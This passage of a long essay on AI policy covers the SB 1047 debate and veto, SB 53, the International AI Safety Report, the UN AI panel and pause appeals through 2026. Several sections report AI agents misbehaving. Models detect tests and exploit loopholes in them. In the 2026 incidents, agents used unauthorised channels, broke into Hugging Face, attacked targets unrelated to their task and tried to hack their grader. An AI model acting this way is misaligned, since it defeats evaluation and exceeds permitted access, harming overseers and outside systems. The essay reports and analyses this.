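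If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties were $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, in addition to any damages. A court would consider whether the company had taken reasonable care, so the company was not automatically liable for a catastrophe.

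### The case for the bill

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard. Under the bill, companies would assess their own risks and not need a licence or anyone's permission to train a model. The signatories argued partly from the pace of progress. They saw a real possibility that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades", and expected rejecting the bill to look even more mistaken within a year, when the next generation of models came out.

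It is hard to say whether that last prediction came true. The leading time horizon on METR's measure grew more than fourfold between December 2024 and August 2025. But there was no known disaster on the scale the bill defined, so each side could claim to have been right.

Most of the case for the bill did not depend on short timelines. Bengio and colleagues said that the timing of the risks was uncertain. They argued that voluntary promises were unreliable because companies had too much to gain from cutting corners, and that employees who reported dangers needed legal protection. In an op-ed that the office of the bill's sponsor helped to arrange, Bengio added that binding rules would put competitors on an equal footing (*Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, 2024). Hinton stressed that nobody forty years ago, himself included, would have predicted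 how far AI would progress (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). His point supports preparing for surprises on any timeline.

People who doubted that progress would be fast could therefore support the bill too. Russell has since held both views, and Gary Marcus did at the time. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus told Li that the bill would require developers to adopt only reasonable safeguards, many of which companies had already promised.

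Wiener's office also cited survey evidence that most AI researchers want safety to be a higher priority. This is weak evidence of support for the bill, because a researcher can want more work on safety and still think a particular liability rule would do harm.

### The case against it

LeCun made the clearest argument based on the pace of progress. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a distorted view of AI's near-term abilities, partly because of "wild overestimates of their employer's lead and their ability to make fast progress".

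LeCun gave no figures, so nobody can score this as a forecast. But the leading time horizon grew about eighteenfold between December 2024 and February 2026, which makes it harder to call the employees' expectations wild. His explanation also doesn't account for the bill's best-known supporters, since Bengio and Russell were professors and Hinton had left Google the year before. LeCun also opposed the bill because he thought it might harm open research.

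This was Li's main concern as well. Li (2024), in the Fortune op-ed *‘The Godmother of AI’*, made five objections, and none of them depends on how fast AI will progress:

- Developers would be liable for misuse that they could not foresee.
- The shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would discourage programmers from building on open models, which anyone can download and modify.
- Students and academic researchers, who rely on open models, would suffer most.
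- The cost and computing thresholds were arbitrary.
- The bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes.

The bill's final text addresses some of these objections. It required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so nobody could have ordered the deletion of a copy on a student's computer. No university was training models that cost $100 million, though Li pointed out that universities might pass that threshold if public investment grew as she wanted. On liability, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* replied that existing law already imposed a duty of reasonable care on AI developers.

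The objection about open models is harder to answer. Under the bill, a developer had to consider what other people might do with a modified copy. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter about an earlier version of the bill, Ng (2024) noted that there was no known way to stop people from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards. If a model was capable of critical harm, its developer might have been unable to release it openly and still show reasonable care. Bengio accepted this consequence because nobody can take back a dangerous model once it has been released. The two sides disagreed here about how much open release is worth and who should decide.

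Ng mainly argued that legislators should regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He said it makes sense to regulate the blender and the bomb, but the motor's maker cannot guarantee what others will build with it.

Ng's motor comparison suits a model that does nothing until someone builds it into a product. It works less well for an AI agent that can carry out a long series of actions by itself, because the harmful behaviour may then come from the model. Ng's argument therefore relies on the view of AI as a tool, which divided the respondents in Field's survey. The motor maker's problem was also smaller under the final bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee.

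The table shows which reasons depend on the pace of progress:

| Reason | Who gave it | Does it depend on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks could emerge within years | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | Yes |
| Companies will not keep voluntary promises when profits are at stake | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | No |
| Nobody can recall an open model after its release | Bengio | No, but it matters more as models improve |
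| Supporters overestimate how fast AI will progress | LeCun | Yes |
| The bill would discourage open models | Li, Ng, LeCun | No |
| The bill would hurt academic research | Li | No |
| Legislators should regulate uses instead of models | Ng | Not directly |
| The harms are hypothetical | Ng | Partly |

The last objection depends partly on pace, since a harm can be hypothetical because it is far off or because it will never happen. Ng did not repeat his Mars comparison in his TIME article, and his argument about motors would apply even if very capable AI were only a few years away.

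Lesser-known AI researchers were also divided. According to Publicnow, faculty and graduate students at several University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

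This objection is stronger if progress is fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling every year. At that rate, a developer could match a 2024 model that needed 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later (10^26 ÷ 3²), for roughly a ninth of the cost. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum stayed in the definition, so a cheaper model with the same dangerous abilities would have been exempt.

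Supporters could reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so a law covering those models gives everyone else some warning. That is a good reason to start with them, but the warning gets shorter the faster algorithms improve.

Newsom also thought the bill was too broad, because it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for something risky. He wanted a law based on each system's actual risks. But someone has to test a system to learn its risks, and the bill would have required those tests for the largest models.

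Finally, Newsom wrote that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". METR published a well-known analysis of that kind the next year, and people who already disagreed interpreted it in opposite ways. Such an analysis would probably not have settled whether California needed the law.

### How much evidence a law needs

After the veto, researchers argued about how much evidence policy should require, a practical case of the evidence dilemma. Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, praised Newsom for insisting on evidence. He also recommended *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a roadmap by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and collaborators including Li and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Song and her collaborators argued that scientists understood the risks of AI too poorly to agree on policy.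 They wanted more research, more disclosure by developers and better ways to detect early signs of danger. They also wanted policymakers to decide in advance which measures should follow from which findings.

Bommasani, Li, Song and their colleagues asked for evidence of *marginal* risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can do without it. This is a sensible test for a chatbot that repeats what is in a library book. SB 1047 included a rough version of the test by excluding harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere. The test is less helpful for a system that acts by itself in ways no existing tool can, because there is no obvious baseline.

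Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can become a reason never to act, especially when the companies that would be regulated control much of the evidence. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research while they sold cigarettes. The three researchers argued that a government that wants evidence should therefore start with laws that produce it, such as duties to document models, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

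This is a persuasive argument for audits, testing and disclosure, but a weaker one for SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because a ban does more harm than those measures if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because smokers were already dying and the companies obscured existing evidence. An AI company's private records may show what its models can do, but not how often such models cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

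In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the related argument that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from known orbits. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no past cases or accepted theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as little more than intuitions.

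The scores from the 2022 forecasting tournament and the effects of wording in surveys both support the view that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. But if so, low estimates are unreliable too, and a legislator cannot use a sceptic's 0.1% as proof that a law is unnecessary.

Estimates of the risk matter more when the law costs more. As an invented example, suppose testing and audits cost developers a total of $100 million a year. If the only danger were a disaster that did $500 million of damage, the law would have to lower the disaster's yearly probability by 20 percentage points to pay for itself. For a disaster that did $500 billion of damage, 0.02 points would be enough. Nobody can measure a change that small, but people with very different estimates of the risk might all find it plausible. They would have much more trouble agreeing on a law that cost a thousand times as much.

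The two sides agreed more than their language suggested. Bommasani, Li and Song wanted developers to disclose more so that researchers could study the risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also wanted more disclosure, because they did not trust companies to volunteer the information.

### Agreement on disclosure

In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about SB 1047, published a joint proposal in TIME. Ball, a policy writer, had opposed the bill and was much less worried about catastrophe than Kokotajlo, who had supported it. They said leading companies should disclose important new abilities when they find them in their own laboratories, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and explain publicly why they think their models are safe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

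Kokotajlo and Ball could agree on disclosure because it is useful whichever of them is right. If Kokotajlo's fears are justified, governments will learn of the danger earlier. If Ball's doubts are justified, the published information should show that stricter rules are unnecessary, and disclosure will have imposed only a modest burden.

Newsom had meanwhile asked Li and other experts to advise him on what should replace the bill. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which Li led with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes, recommended disclosure, outside assessment of risks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It took a broader view of evidence than many of SB 1047's opponents had, arguing that policymakers could use simulations, expert judgement and the history of other industries to predict some harms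 before they occur. Li had not come to support SB 1047, but she had helped recommend several of the measures its supporters wanted.

SB 53, another bill by Wiener, became law in September 2025. Clark Barrett, a co-director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called it a "positive step" in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. It left out the parts of SB 1047 that had caused most of the argument:

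| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models or companies | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
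| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Legislators softened the new bill through amendments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business groups opposed it or asked for amendments.

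Supporters gave up much larger penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum for one violation under SB 53. Breaking a published promise may still hurt a company's reputation, but only if someone finds out, and SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

Keeping internal risks confidential matters most to people who expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly inside one company, because they would want outsiders to see evidence of the acceleration before a release. People who expect AI to change the world through gradual adoption lose less if outsiders have to wait until a product is on the market.

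Researchers also agreed on a voluntary approach. In 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 813, which would let companies choose to have their AI tested. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig were among those who signed a letter supporting it. In *Open Letter*, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues praised the bill because it could adapt as the technology changed, which answers one of Newsom's complaints about fixed thresholds. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reports that such milder proposals were attracting people who had opposed the wider bill a year earlier.

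The letter came from Fathom, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 813, so it is not a neutral sample of opinion. Voluntary testing also leaves out any company that declines to take part. Bengio argued in 2024 that the most reckless company should not decide how much risk the public takes, and a voluntary scheme does little to stop it from doing so.

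## The International AI Safety Report: writing a joint assessment without agreeing on speed

The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence on *general-purpose AI*, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and recommends no policies. Its contributors therefore commit to much less than researchers who joined the SB 1047 debate, who had to support or oppose a specific bill. This has allowed people who expect very different rates of progress to write the report together.

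### Who writes it and who decides

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support the report. Britain, the host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the report. Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Bengio chooses the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Panel members who still object to the near-final text can record their views in a footnote or an appendix.

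The contributors include people from both sides of several disputes over AI. Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and Arvind Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who disagreed about how much evidence a law needs, were both in the writing group.

The rules also require neutrality on policy. The writers explain that policymakers must decide for themselves how cautious to be about uncertain risks. Neutrality makes agreement easier, because Kapoor and Russell don't have to agree on what a government should do with the findings. The writers have not always kept strictly to the rule. In 2024 they made a mild recommendation, concluding that the precautionary principle called for urgent efforts to build consensus and for more resources to address the risks.

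### How each edition describes the pace

The first version was an interim report by 75 experts, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The full report followed in January 2025, as *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). A shorter update on capabilities, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), came out that October, and another on safeguards in November. The second full edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The wording on pace changed each time:

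| Edition | Wording | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Experts variously expect AI to advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" | Some experts hold each view |
| January 2025 | Advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Each of these futures is possible |
| October 2025 | Big changes can take "months, sometimes weeks" | AI is changing quickly now |
| February 2026 | Anything "from incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration" | Progress could also stop before 2030 |

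According to the 2024 report, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The report does not indicate how large either group was. It attributes the split to disagreement over whether more computing power and data would be enough to overcome AI's weaknesses or whether researchers would need new breakthroughs. It also lists three common reasons why experts disagree about *risk*. Experts expect different rates of progress, expect society to take different precautions, and disagree about how well those precautions would work.

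By January 2025 the International AI Safety Report was describing possible futures as well as opinions, which makes it harder for an official to dismiss either extreme as somebody's personal view. The October wording describes recent events and is not a forecast, since a field can change every month for years and then stall.

The 2026 edition is more specific. It includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical comparison:

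| Progress | What AI can do in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
| Slows | The work of a useful assistant | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, given high-level directions | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
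| Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The International AI Safety Report calls all four scenarios plausible and finds little consensus on which is most likely. But it says most experts expect AI to keep improving, so only a minority appear to expect a complete stall.

Even descriptions of current abilities depend on what the writer emphasizes. According to the list of key developments in the 2026 edition, AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), mentions tasks of "multiple hours". Both descriptions fit the data, because agents had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 20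 to 30 minutes and a 50% success rate on tasks that take about two and a half hours.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report explained the evidence dilemma most fully in its January 2025 edition. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, and the 2026 edition added that ineffective ones can become entrenched. A government that waits may be unprepared, or may act too late to prevent the harm.

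The faster a risk appears, the worse the dilemma becomes. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A university that commissioned a two-year study before changing its exams would have got the results too late. So people who agree that the dilemma exists can still disagree about how serious it is, because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

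The International AI Safety Report describes two arrangements that could help. In one, a company or government watches for early warnings and decides in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguards. In the other, developers must provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because the first arrangement lets a developer carry on and the second makes it wait. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards before releasing the models, although nobody had shown that the models were dangerous.

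Both arrangements rely on good tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability that the tests miss will not trigger any action. Most such arrangements are also voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices.

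To gauge the pace of progress, the writers suggest monitoring performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of ability. They also cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, but the superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. That result is a good candidate for a warning sign because it would more than double the sceptical group's estimate. However, it might come very late, since AI that can do month-long research projects may be close to automating the rest of the research.

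### Objections and late results

Only one panel member put objections on record in the interim report. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland found its tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more about education, democracy and human rights. He did not object to how the report treated the pace of progress. Members who expected progress to slow or to accelerate explosively had little reason to object either, because the text already included both views. The 2025 and 2026 editions have no separate section for differing views.

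New results were a bigger problem for the report than dissent. The writers stopped considering new evidence on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out the next month, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had done much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note under his own name that, unlike the joint text, leaned towards expecting fast progress. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or accelerate, but warned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would perform on open-ended work.

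The 2026 edition, published on 3 February, covers evidence from before December 2025. It assumed that the 80% time horizon doubles every seven months, and projected that AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027. At that rate, going from half an hour to four hours takes 21 months. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly four hours in early 2026. The edition also judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in doesn't prove that judgment wrong, because the judgment concerned situations in which nobody has a clear way to regain control, but it is relevant evidence that the report came out too early to include.

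The International AI Safety Report reduces delay by issuing a series of updates, but each one covers only part of the subject. Bengio wrote in October 2025 that AI was moving too fast for a single yearly publication.

### Whether such a wide range is useful

The main objection to the statement about pace is that almost nothing that happens before 2030 could contradict it, though this also keeps it from going out of date. Suppose a hypothetical safety rule would cost $1 billion, and would prevent $10 billion of damage only if AI progress became three times as fast. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of that speedup is above 10%. The pilot study's AI experts put the chance at 20%, for an expected benefit of $2 billion, while its superforecasters put it at 8%, for $0.8 billion. These estimates fall on either side of 10%, so a minister who reads both still doesn't know whether to adopt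 the rule.

Bengio and colleagues reply that this uncertainty makes it essential to plan for several scenarios. They also want regulators to consider rules that still work if the pace changes. They estimate that AI algorithms become between two and six times as efficient each year, which compounds over four years to between 16-fold (2⁴) and about 1,300-fold (6⁴). A fixed computing threshold could therefore become outdated gradually or very quickly. Planning for both is good advice for measures that help in most scenarios or are easy to adjust, but it doesn't help a government decide on an expensive measure that is worthwhile only if progress accelerates.

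They make a similar point about how quickly people adopt AI. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often takes another three to five years to reach wide use in hospitals, while programmers took up AI assistants much faster. A policy may be premature if it assumes rapid adoption, or too weak if it assumes slow adoption.

The UK government said that bodies like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the AI report's principles. The IPCC has a more precise way to describe uncertainty. It rates its confidence in key findings from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

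The International AI Safety Report mostly describes uncertainty in ordinary words. A confidence scale would help readers distinguish well-supported findings from weak ones. The finding that AI improved at mathematics in 2025 would presumably get high confidence, and a projection of programming ability in 2030 much lower confidence. The scale would also show whether experts disagree because there is little evidence or because they interpret plentiful evidence differently.

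But a confidence scale would not narrow the forecast of pace. The IPCC estimates the warming that would follow from each of several possible emissions paths, without predicting how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In 2021 it found that an intermediate path would very likely lead to 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. It can make such estimates because it has physical models that have been tested against the past climate. Nobody has an equivalent model for estimating the range of abilities that a given level of investment in AI would produce. The OECD's AI scenarios describe different results, not different causes as emissions paths do, so they leave out the step from cause to result that makes the climate ranges informative.

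Governments also approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line. This makes the findings harder for them to disown, but a full assessment takes years. Governments only advise on the AI report, so it can come out every year, but it commits them to much less.

### Whose views shape the findings

Readers could reasonably suspect that the findings lean towards danger, because Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and has final say over the text. The report also focuses on risks and does not weigh them against AI's benefits. When Bengio argued for an international agreement on AI in a February 2026 interview, he spoke as a researcher, not as the report's chair.

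The text is more balanced than this suggests. The January 2025 edition reports that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it is only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid change, has advised on all three main editions. This doesn't mean he accepts every finding, but the writers have at least had to hear his objections.

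The choice of topics may shape the report's findings more than the choice of people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first full edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk, and argued that a reliable system is not necessarily safe. A face-recognition system could work exactly as its makers intended and still harm people if the police misused it. The 2026 edition has a section on society's resilience, the approach that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. However, the writers also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, so the report now covers less of what AI ethics researchers study.

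Twenty-nine countries, including China, India and the United Kingdom, nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States was not on the list. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page still named an official from the US Commerce Department. According to *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a blog post critical of the decision, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new edition.

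The report is a limited statement of the evidence, and governments that back it do not necessarily share the views in it. Even so, the US government has not endorsed it, although American researchers helped write it. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government has more power over them than any other government does.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, and plans a fuller report for 2027. The panel's subjects include human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also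 warns of the evidence dilemma in much the same terms as the earlier reports.

The panel sounds more definite about pace than the February report does. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports that the panel found the complexity of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. The panel expects AI agents to do tasks "soon" that take programmers days or weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The February report projected tasks of several days for 2030, provided the trend continued.

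The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa told reporters "the pace is not slowing" and that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. These statements are compatible because scientists can agree that progress has not slowed without agreeing on what will happen next. Bengio said that AI's capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. People can accept this without agreeing on a date for AGI, since even moderate progress is too fast if institutions adapt more slowly.

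The UN panel's role is scientific, but it also called for more international cooperation and technical expertise. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments not to wait. The two reports don't independently confirm each other, since Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

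## Calls to pause or slow development, from 2023 to 2026

Bengio keeps policy recommendations out of the reports he chairs, but under his own name he has signed three public appeals about the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, wrote the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which it announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, wrote *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. Two more appeals came from inside the industry in 2026. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

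### What the five texts ask for

| Text | Claim about speed | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 by September 2023 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and executives |
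| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Companies aim to outdo people at nearly all mental tasks within the coming decade | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 50,000 by November 2025 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI may soon automate AI research, and progress could then outrun human control | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace | 1,171 employees by 29 July 2026 |
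| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer | Slow the growth of capabilities, in three steps | Amodei alone |

The number of signatures is a poor measure of support, because the Future of Life Institute invited the public to sign and kept collecting names. The superintelligence statement had more than 1,000 signatures at launch, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Future of Life Institute (2025) counted over 15,000 later the same day, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives over 50,000. Looking at who signed each text is more useful, especially the signers who would have had to do what it asked.

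The pause letter contained the most precise request, a six-month pause. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause did not cover other AI research or products already on the market. Six months is slightly less than one doubling of the time horizon on METR's long-run trend. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to the launch announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, all three signed the extinction statement two months later, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. That statement included no request to stop any work, so executives could sign it and still train larger models.

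*Pacing the Frontier* says the world "may need the option to buy time" but leaves open whether anyone should use that option now. Someone who thinks a slowdown today would be a mistake can still want governments to be capable of one. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, along with Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic.

Vaguer requests drew wider support within the industry, but among the general public the most drastic of the five, a ban on superintelligence, collected the most names. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the ban's supporters included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and a co-founder of Apple. A scientist who signed the call for the ban stressed in Asia Times that it was not a temporary pause.

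How much people would give up under such a ban depends on when they expect superintelligence. A researcher who thinks it is a century away would lose very little by supporting the ban, whereas a company that hopes to build it in five years would have to change its plans at once. The statement is also vague about how the ban would end, since it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a broad consensus.

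### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. OpenAI's case was the most serious. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents.

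People could draw at least three lessons from this. If the companies ran their tests carelessly, they need better security and someone to check it, but they can continue at the same speed. If nobody knows how to train agents to stay within their instructions, better security will contain the problem without fixing it, and developers need time for alignment research. If agents are improving very quickly, the next incident could be far worse.

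Amodei combined the second and third. He wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His worry was that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident supports a slowdown only if one also expects rapid progress, because a developer with ten years to spare could fix the fault first. At four months per doubling, 6 to 12 months is only one and a half to three doublings of the time horizon, which seems a small step between the two outcomes. (The time horizon doesn't measure hacking ability, and Amodei gives no calculation.)

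Amodei also denied that the break-in was one company's failure, since other companies had similar incidents. But the same pattern would appear if the whole industry were careless. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers it irrelevant whether the cause was uncontrollable technology or negligence, because the danger had become real to people either way. The cause does matter for what governments should do, because audits are a good remedy for negligence but a weak one for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

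There is little direct evidence about whose minds the incidents changed. Amodei says the Hugging Face break-in and the faster progress since the summer convinced him. The employees' statement does not mention the break-in and bases its case entirely on automated research. People who doubted that progress was fast had no obvious reason to revise their forecasts, because a break-in shows what agents do with their current abilities, but little about how soon they will gain new ones.

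### How researchers responded

Hinton and Bengio agree about the danger but at first favored different remedies. Bengio signed the pause letter on 29 March 2023 (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). Hinton did not sign it, and in May 2023 he told Reuters that pausing research was unrealistic. He signed the extinction statement that same month and the call for a ban in 2025.

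LeCun refused to sign the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. When the extinction statement came out, he replied that it was too early to discuss making superhuman AI safe because nobody had a design for a machine as intelligent as a dog. Like Ng's argument about Mars, this objection is about the pace of progress. If LeCun expected such a machine soon, he would need a different objection to keep his position.

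Gary Marcus shared LeCun's doubts about language models but signed the letter. He argued that widely used but unreliable systems could do serious harm, for example by spreading misinformation, long before anyone built AGI. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, also doubted the talk of powerful digital minds, but she and three co-authors opposed the letter. They thought it distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power, and they wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data. Marcus and Gebru both wanted regulation without expecting superintelligence soon, and so did Russell when he signed the call for a ban in 2025. Li's objections to SB 1047 did not depend on the pace of progress either, and she later favoured disclosure.

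Employees of AI companies gave different reasons for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company would leave on its own. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of testing AI capabilities. Laura Weidinger, also at Google, argued that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so her argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

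Dawn Song's signature is the most interesting because in 2024 she led the roadmap that called for better evidence before policy. By July 2026 she was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and she wrote that progress was accelerating and that her own evaluations showed agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software. By signing, she acted on some of the evidence she had asked for, but the request was to develop tools, which is consistent with her earlier view that policymakers should prepare their responses in advance.

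These comments come from people who chose to sign and to explain why, so they don't show what most employees think. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 were evenly split between wanting faster and slower progress.

### How executives responded

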